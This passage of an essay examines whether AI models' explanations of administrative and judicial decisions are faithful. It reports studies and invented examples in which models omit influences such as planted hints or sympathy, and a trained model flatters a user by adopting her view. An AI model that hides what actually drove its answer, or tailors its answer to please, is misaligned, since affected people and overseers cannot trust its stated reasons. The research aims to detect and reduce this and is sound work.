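- It could ask for a new decision in the same conversation. The model would then be working from text that includes the refusal, and might simply defend it.
- It could run the same file again in a fresh session. That produces a new decision, but nothing in it responds to the court's objection, and any change is down to chance.
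- It could correct the error first and then start a fresh session. This comes closest to the SEC's duty, as Murphy described it, to "deal with the problem afresh".

In an invented example, a woman with a back injury applies for a hardship grant, and an agency's model rejects her application. The model's explanation is that a four-month gap in her treatment records suggests she had recovered. A court remands the case because the agency overlooked a letter in the file showing that her clinic had closed for those months.

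The agency first runs the original file 100 times in separate sessions. The model refuses in 58 runs and approves in 42. The refusals mention the gap in treatment or her savings, while the approvals mention her surgeon's report or the cost of her care. All 100 explanations are fluent, and the facts in them are correct.

Each explanation could be faithful to its own run, if the written steps actually led to that answer. But none of them explains why she was refused, because the same file also produces approvals. An honest letter would have to explain that the model's answer on her file varies between runs and that she was refused by chance.

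If the system refuses a file in 58% of runs and approves it in 42%, an official who wants a particular result can rerun the file and keep the run they like. Five runs have a 98.7% chance of producing at least one refusal (1 − 0.42⁵) and a 93.4% chance of producing at least one approval (1 − 0.58⁵). The official can therefore nearly always get either outcome, with reasons, and the applicant will never see the discarded runs.

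The agency can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and saving all of them. Following the majority would still leave much to luck, since a majority of five runs would refuse her only about 65% of the time. With 101 runs the figure rises to about 95%, but the steadier result gives her no better reason for the decision. Turning off the model's randomness would hide the split by producing the same answer every time, and a trivial rewording of the file might still change that answer. A 58–42 split is a good reason to give the file to a person, who could use the model's arguments on both sides.

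Reruns could also help a judge decide whether the agency's mistake was harmless. The agency could point the model to the clinic's letter and run the file another 100 times. If refusals fell from 58 to 12, the mistake clearly mattered. A fall to 55 would be no evidence that the mistake mattered, since the difference of 3 has a standard error of about 7. But this answers the judge's question only if the model makes the decision. If an official decides, the reruns show only what advice the official would have received.

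### Ten questions for a record

A court can check how often an agency reran a file only if someone kept the runs. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes proposes that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain a decision, know its limits, reconstruct it and challenge it. From these four uses he derives ten questions, each included because leaving it unanswered would defeat at least one of the uses.

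He then tries the questions on a format he did not design. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that remove posts or restrict accounts must submit their reasons to a public database. Brandes graded the database's format, and then 25 real statements from 25 platforms:

| Question | Can the format hold an answer? | Statements with a full answer, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Partly | 7 |
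| Why was the matter not already settled? | No | 0 |
| What material did the decider use? | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Yes | 7 |
| What was the result, where, and for how long? | Yes | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No | 1 |
| Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | No | 0 |
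| Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds? | No | 0 |

The platforms often put little useful information in the fields they had. The format has a field for why the content broke the rule, but 18 of the 25 statements didn't give that reason in any free text, or 24 on a stricter reading. The one statement that gave a reason on both readings concerned a browser extension that asked for two permissions it did not use. One platform filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted copying in a date so that it could upload the statement.

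The sample is small, 23 of the statements come from a single day, and a language model graded them while Brandes checked the grading. The zero for challenges is also weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because information about challenges belongs in the statement sent to the user and the public database has no field for it.

In the hardship case, the question about repeating the decision would help the woman most, because the agency would have to disclose the split to answer it honestly. Brandes would also have the agency record the model's output as evidence and state separately who adopted it and under which rule.

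### Records that conform and records that are true

Filling in every field only makes a record conform to its format. Brandes made 164 defective versions of three invented records, each with one fault. The basic format check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. He built the faults himself, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often such a check catches real errors. The more telling result is that the record still passed when he blanked all 19 fields that answer the ten questions.

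Brandes's stricter checks catch blank fields, but checks of this kind can't detect a lie. One of the invented records describes a dispute over whether to label an item as a medical device. Two annotators disagreed with a third, and an adjudicator decided. Brandes rewrote the record to show that everyone had agreed. The false version passed every check and still read well. To expose it, someone would have to compare it with the annotation platform's log, which the adjudicator did not write.

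Another of his test records accurately reports a wrong decision. The rule flags certain changes to a clinical trial if they are made after enrolment began, but the system flagged one made before. This record passes every check too, but a reader can still find the mistake by comparing two dates, and it shows where to send an objection.

An agency that uses a model could apply this lesson by having a system outside the deciding official's control save every run automatically. Reviewers could then check the official's account against an independent record.

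In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose a framework they call reviewability. As Brandes summarises it, they divide automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask what an organisation should record at each stage. In the case of the woman with the back injury, the record of her refusal could look complete even if the commissioning records showed that nobody had tested whether the model gave stable answers. Cobbe, Lee and Singh leave the format of the records to later work, and Brandes offers his ten questions as a format for individual decisions.

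### Caputo's proposal to defer to audits

Caputo argues that courts should rely less on explanations. In his view, judges who ask agencies to translate a model's output into conventional reasons invite post-hoc rationalisation and learn only that the agency can produce a plausible account. He wants each agency to keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records what the system does, how often officials overrule it, how it performs for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, the known limits of its explanations, and every update.

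Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if independent auditors confirmed that the agency met specified auditing standards. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the auditors missed. An update that changed which factors drive the results could require public notice, even if the approval rate stayed the same.

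Caputo considers the objection that his proposal adds procedure to agencies that already have too much. He replies that one audit can serve many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the systems do. He accepts that his proposal fails if the cost doesn't grow more slowly. He also concedes that an agency's own auditors may share its blind spots, so he would add outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which would need more technical staff.

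A hardship model that agrees with expert panels on 97% of files and treats different groups alike could well pass an audit and still decide the woman's file almost at random. She could rebut the presumption by showing that repeated runs of her file give different results, but few applicants can arrange for their files to be rerun. Deference to audits seems better suited to deciding whether an agency may use a model at all than to deciding whether a particular applicant received a real reason. Auditors could reduce this problem by rerunning a sample of files and requiring the agency to send those with inconsistent results to an official.

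### Writing for the court and for the grader

Any check on explanations gives people a reason to write for the checker. Caputo describes the "defensive documentation" that American agencies produce because they expect lawsuits. The government took three years to revise one number, its limit on fine particles in the air, and the explanation ran to 200 pages, although the statute asks for a "concise general statement". Much of that length was probably useful, since the science is difficult and the public sent 700,000 comments. But a lawyer who has lost a case over a missing paragraph will add that paragraph next time, whether or not anyone has given the point more thought.

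Training can have a similar effect on a model. Developers score the model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If graders prefer explanations that sound careful, the model learns to write them. To reward faithfulness, developers have to score explanations against what the model does, which they can do with counterfactual tests.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train models to give more faithful reasoning. They ask a model each question with and without a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion. A second model reads the first model's reasoning on the hinted question and predicts what the first model answers without the hint. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If not, the first model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence.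 Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

Before training, the second model detected only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to a logic question. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Instructing models to be faithful worked much less well. Training against the same score without the rewriting step took over five times as long to reach a similar result, and it lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187. With rewriting, the length hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from mentioning more of everything.

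The method does not discourage a model from following hints. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and says she thinks the answer is no. The trained model reasons that most people would call it wrong, then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answers no. The model now explains its answer faithfully, but its reason for giving that answer is still bad.

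The gains were also narrow, carrying over to new hints in favour of an answer but hardly to hints against one. On a score that combines detections and false alarms, a large Qwen3 model rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favour, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against. When Hase and Potts used varied follow-up questions instead of hints, predictions improved by about two percentage points, and in some tests the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, not its reasoning. A bank therefore could not assume that a model trained to disclose following a professor's hint would also disclose that an applicant's religion had influenced its answer.

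*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn to recognise an influence without learning to disclose it. The researchers inserted words into questions and trained two small models to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their decision. The correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for one model and from 0.11 to 0.55 for the other. But when the same models explained their decisions, they often wrote that the word had no effect.

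The researchers then rewarded explanations directly. A model earned a point if it mentioned a word that had changed its decision or left out a word that had not. The correlation between a word's influence on the decision and whether the model mentioned it reached 0.54 and 0.40 for the two models. After training on random words, one model could also slightly disclose the influence of a user's opinion, with a correlation of 0.18, but the other could not.

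Cheah and colleagues scored these explanations against a list of which words mattered, which they made before training and did not update as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the gain in accuracy may have come from the model's decisions drifting to fit the list.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for making this kind of training general. Developers usually score one answer at a time, which cannot reveal that a model contradicts itself across two conversations. Pres and colleagues would score groups of related answers together and add the result to the usual training objective:

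total score = usual score + λ × consistency score

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. For explanations, the consistency score measures whether the model behaves as it described. The paper reports no experiments of its own, but it describes several ways such training could go wrong. A model could avoid contradicting itself by giving answers too cautious to be useful, so the paper proposes rewarding helpful and specific answers as well. And if people judge consistency by reading explanations, they may reward persuasive explanations, which is the problem the training was supposed to solve.

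Developers also have to choose whether to change the explanation or the decision when the two don't match. Suppose the hardship model cites medical evidence in its letters but refuses applicants with certain surnames more often. Training could make the model disclose the effect of surnames, or make it decide based on the medical evidence it cites. Both would raise the consistency score, but only the second would give those applicants a fair decision.

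## Whether human reasons meet the same standard

A developer who trains a model until its explanations match its behaviour holds the model to a standard that courts don't normally apply to people. Without strong evidence of bad faith, American judges don't investigate whether an official's stated reasons produced the decision. Jurors give no reasons, and Katz and Zamir (2025) point out in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons.

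Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, doubt that people could give much more faithful reasons if courts asked them to. They write that even the judge who made a ruling may not know its true causes, because "the human mind is much like a black box". If so, both people and machines would fail a test of faithfulness, and it would be odd to apply it only to machines.

### What people know about their own choices

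In a classic study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Learning "ocean-moon", for instance, made them more likely to answer "Tide" when they were asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason, saying instead that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. They volunteered these cues less often than language models disclose planted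 hints, but the cues were also subtler.

A third experiment suggests where such reasons come from. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This did not change how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who saw it only afterwards predicted almost exactly the effect the others reported. The students seem to have relied on a general theory of what moves readers rather than memory of their own reaction. The same may be true of models, whose explanations Mayne and colleagues could swap with little loss.

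In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced experiments on what they call choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then gave them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In some rounds they used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only about 13% of these swaps as they happened. The rest of the time they justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. Wang cites this line of work as a warning that convincing reasons may not reveal the source of a decision.

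Other findings are more favorable to human self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and critics soon objected that some of the early studies used the wrong statistical tests. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people how much weight they had given each feature of the options they chose between. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted people's choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times the rate expected by chance.

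These results are compatible with the older ones. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report a cause accurately when it was prominent and plausible, as a product's features are. People do worse with influences that seem irrelevant, such as the order of the stockings. This is a problem for courts, because the influences they most want to detect are often ones the decision-maker would consider irrelevant.

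*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment has misled people about introspection. Someone may know how they made a decision without knowing what caused them to make it that way. Even if this is right, it doesn't much help a refused applicant, who wants to know the cause.

### Judges and a sympathetic defendant

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran a legal version of these experiments. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a military leader, had supported forces that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether he was guilty of aiding those crimes if he had not specifically directed his help towards them.

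The researchers randomly gave the judges an earlier decision that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. They also randomly varied the defendant, who either deeply regretted the war and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His attitude after the war had no obvious bearing on the legal question.

Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45%. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy points. They never mentioned what the defendant was like, though this apparently had a large influence on the judges' decisions as a group.

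This experiment was small, and because each judge decided only once, it can't show which judges were swayed by sympathy. Some of their explanations may have been faithful. Later studies give more support to its finding that precedent had a weak influence than to its finding that sympathy had a strong one. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) again used a war crimes appeal, with 299 judges from seven countries. They found that the effect of precedent was barely detectable and probably smaller than that of irrelevant facts about the defendant.

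### The same case before a language model

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the 2016 case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, running it 25 times for each combination of precedent and defendant. They also compared it with 91 American law students, whom Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making*, had tested on the same case. In this table, the first two rows cover only cases in which the precedent supported conviction, and the percentages in them follow from the differences that Posner and Saran report:

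| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld the sympathetic man's conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upheld the unsympathetic man's conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reasons mention precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
| Reasons mention the statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
| Reasons mention policy | 16% | 63% | 0% |
| Reasons mention sympathy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The judges, the students and GPT-4o all left sympathy out of their reasons. For the students and GPT-4o this was apparently accurate, because sympathy had no measurable effect on their decisions. It did have a measurable effect on the judges' decisions, but someone who read only the explanations could not have known that. GPT-4o's reasons always supported its verdict, whereas three judges voted to reverse the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it, perhaps because they were short of time.

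GPT-4o's explanations were less reliable when Posner and Saran changed its instructions. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it mostly wrote that the defendant's later good works did not outweigh his crimes. The precedent no longer had a detectable effect on its verdicts, but GPT-4o still cited the precedent in 89% of its explanations. In another version, GPT-4o assessed the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Sympathy then did affect its answers, but it again did not mention sympathy in its explanations. Posner and Saran describe this effect as the opposite of the one on judges, because GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant.

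Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other settings and models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1. In 12 of these repetitions, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. In eight repetitions the model read every document in full, and sympathy had some effect in four of those, though in one the effect was reversed. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it worked from summaries. But it received summaries of only the precedent and the trial judgment. The sympathetic details were in the facts and the lawyers' briefs, which it read in full.

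Posner and Saran also say that an AI judge built to behave like a human one would have to respond to influences outside the law and then write purely legal reasons that hid them. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge. This weakens the complaint that AI is held to a double standard, because few people who tolerate this defect in human judges would choose to build it into a new system.

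### Reasons as commitments

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended reason-giving on grounds that don't depend on what caused a decision. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), he starts from the observation that a reason is typically "a rule, principle, standard, norm, or maxim broader than the decision itself" (quoted in Wasserman Rozen and colleagues). Someone who gives a reason is therefore committed, at least initially, to deciding other cases it covers in the same way.

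Suppose the city's written reason for refusing the café's outdoor tables is that the pavement is less than two metres wide. If the city lets the bakery next door put out tables on the same pavement, the café owner can demand equal treatment without knowing what the officer was thinking. She can also challenge the reason itself by measuring the pavement or showing that a wheelchair can pass. Even if the officer refused only out of dislike for her, she can hold the city to its written reason.

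In a discrimination case, the bakery would be a comparator, and the permission it received would be evidence that the officer's stated reason was false. If giving a reason commits the officer to applying it consistently, the unequal treatment is itself the fault, even if the officer sincerely believed the reason.

How strongly a reason binds depends on the legal system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, lawyers in some countries may cite earlier cases, but courts must justify their decisions by other legal materials, such as legislation. The experiments on judges raise a further doubt, because if precedent barely affects how judges decide, their commitments may bind them less than the theory assumes. A defender of the theory could reply that the precedents in the war crimes experiment were persuasive rather than binding, and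 came from other judges. Outside the laboratory, the losing side would also point out an inconsistency and could appeal.

### Does a model keep its commitments?

A language model usually starts each session with no record of the reasons it gave before, unless someone supplies its earlier decisions. It may still be consistent, because the same model tends to weigh facts in similar ways, but *Judge AI* gives some reason to doubt this. Posner and Saran later reran all 100 of GPT-4o's decisions with the same random seeds, which are meant to make the model repeat its random choices, and the outcome changed in 24. GPT-4o did not consistently meet the simplest commitment, which is to decide an identical case the same way.

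Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o a 1949 essay by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide a case. It predicted that two of them, whom it labelled a natural lawyer and a pragmatist, would reverse the sympathetic man's conviction. When they told it to apply each of the five philosophies itself, it upheld the conviction every time but gave different reasons. As a legal realist, for example, it wrote about the realities of modern warfare. Reasons that adapt to a fixed outcome do little to constrain the next decision.

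Explanations did help predict decisions in Mayne and colleagues' tests, so models partly behave as their reasons suggest. An agency can also take on the commitment itself, for example by storing the reasons from every letter and checking new decisions against them before sending them out. Human institutions already work this way, since a new official has to respect policies that other people wrote. The agency would have to correct decisions that broke its commitments or explain why the new case was different.

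### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues think that people affected by automated decisions need a justification, not an account of causes. They borrow philosophy's distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act. They give the example of John, who donates blood to get a free test for a disease he may have. His motive explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

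Babic and colleagues also argue that people can trust a system without understanding it. Millions of people take paracetamol because regulators have tested it, even though scientists still don't fully know how it works. Understanding a system also isn't enough to make people trust it. Babic and colleagues imagine a perfectly transparent system for allocating organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. People would trust this system less once they learned how it works.

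On their view, a patient low in the queue for a kidney should receive a justification based on medical need, the chance of success and fairness to others. They think a person should write it, because machines shouldn't weigh values. The justification can be written after the decision, since it doesn't claim to report what caused the decision. They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the quality of a trial judge's reasons without asking what actually led the judge to the ruling.

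They mainly criticize explanation methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision after the fact. Their criticism is less convincing against counterfactual tests, which rerun the actual system.

Babic and colleagues' own examples show why causes still matter. People know about the penalty for red sports cars only because that system is transparent. In an opaque system, a driver who lost a place in the queue because of their car could receive an excellent justification based on age and need. In another example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away black patients four times as often as white ones. Babic and colleagues say this may be acceptable if the white patients were sicker, but not if the hospital was failing to recognise illness in black patients. Someone has to investigate what caused the difference before anyone can justify it. Babic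 and colleagues could reply that auditing the whole system would settle this without explaining each decision. That seems right for the hospital's policy, but an audit wouldn't tell a particular patient whether the system missed their illness.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues go further and suggest that a right to explanations of AI decisions may sometimes do more harm than good. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a survey of hundreds of papers, which found that work on making explanations persuasive or raising users' trust had grown sharply while work on transparency had levelled off. They acknowledge that they have no alternative to offer.

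An applicant who receives no reasons, however, has nothing to test. If she is told that her debts were too high, she can check the figure, compare her case with those of other applicants or ask the organisation to rerun her file with lower debts, even if that reason is false. The sceptics can fairly reply that few applicants will do any of this and that most will believe the letter. That is a better argument for making the organisation test its explanations before sending them than for sending none.

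### Oaths, colleagues and careers

Human reasons also have institutional support beyond oaths and disclosure laws. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note that people care about their reputation and their colleagues' approval, and dislike losing on review. An official who invents a reason risks being exposed by someone who saw the decision being made. A model has no career at stake, although its developer and the agency using it do have something to lose.

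These pressures discourage lying, but they do much less about influences that people don't notice. Federal judges swear an oath too, and the ones in the 2016 experiment still left sympathy out of the reasons they gave, although nothing in their careers depended on it. Salem gives another example in The Regulatory Review. The Clean Air Act forbids the Environmental Protection Agency to consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, but its officials may do so unconsciously, and neither an oath nor a disclosure law would reveal that.

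Rerunning a model can reveal an undisclosed influence on its decision, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. There is also more reason to look for one in a model than in a judge, because a factor that sways a model can affect every file an agency gives it. A judge's sympathies affect only that judge's cases, and a colleague may lean the other way.

### When the law asks for the real motive

Even when there is a good reason for a decision, courts sometimes have to look for the motive behind it. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that it would matter if a trial judge had taken a bribe, which they call an extreme exception. But the exception is wider, because the law on job discrimination, jury selection and retaliation for protected speech also depends on why someone acted. A prosecutor may have a good argument for removing a juror and still break the law by removing her because she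 is black.

Treating reasons as commitments doesn't solve this problem. A prosecutor can give a different acceptable reason for striking each juror and never face another juror to whom exactly the same reason applies. In Flowers, only the overall pattern of strikes and questions revealed the discrimination behind the individual reasons.

Courts normally judge the reasons officials state, so supporters of justification can say that these cases fit their view. But the rule exists partly because questioning officials is burdensome and they face consequences for lying. Rerunning a model is much easier than questioning an official, and experiments have repeatedly found influences that models' explanations leave out. It is therefore reasonable to test models more strictly than people, even if human explanations turn out to be no more faithful.

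A model may not have a motive in the ordinary sense. If it refuses more applicants with certain surnames, perhaps nobody at the bank intended that or knew about it. A court could use a counterfactual test to decide whether the surname changed the decision. But if the court requires proof that someone intended to discriminate, it might find no one who did, and the applicant could lose despite clear evidence of what caused the refusal.
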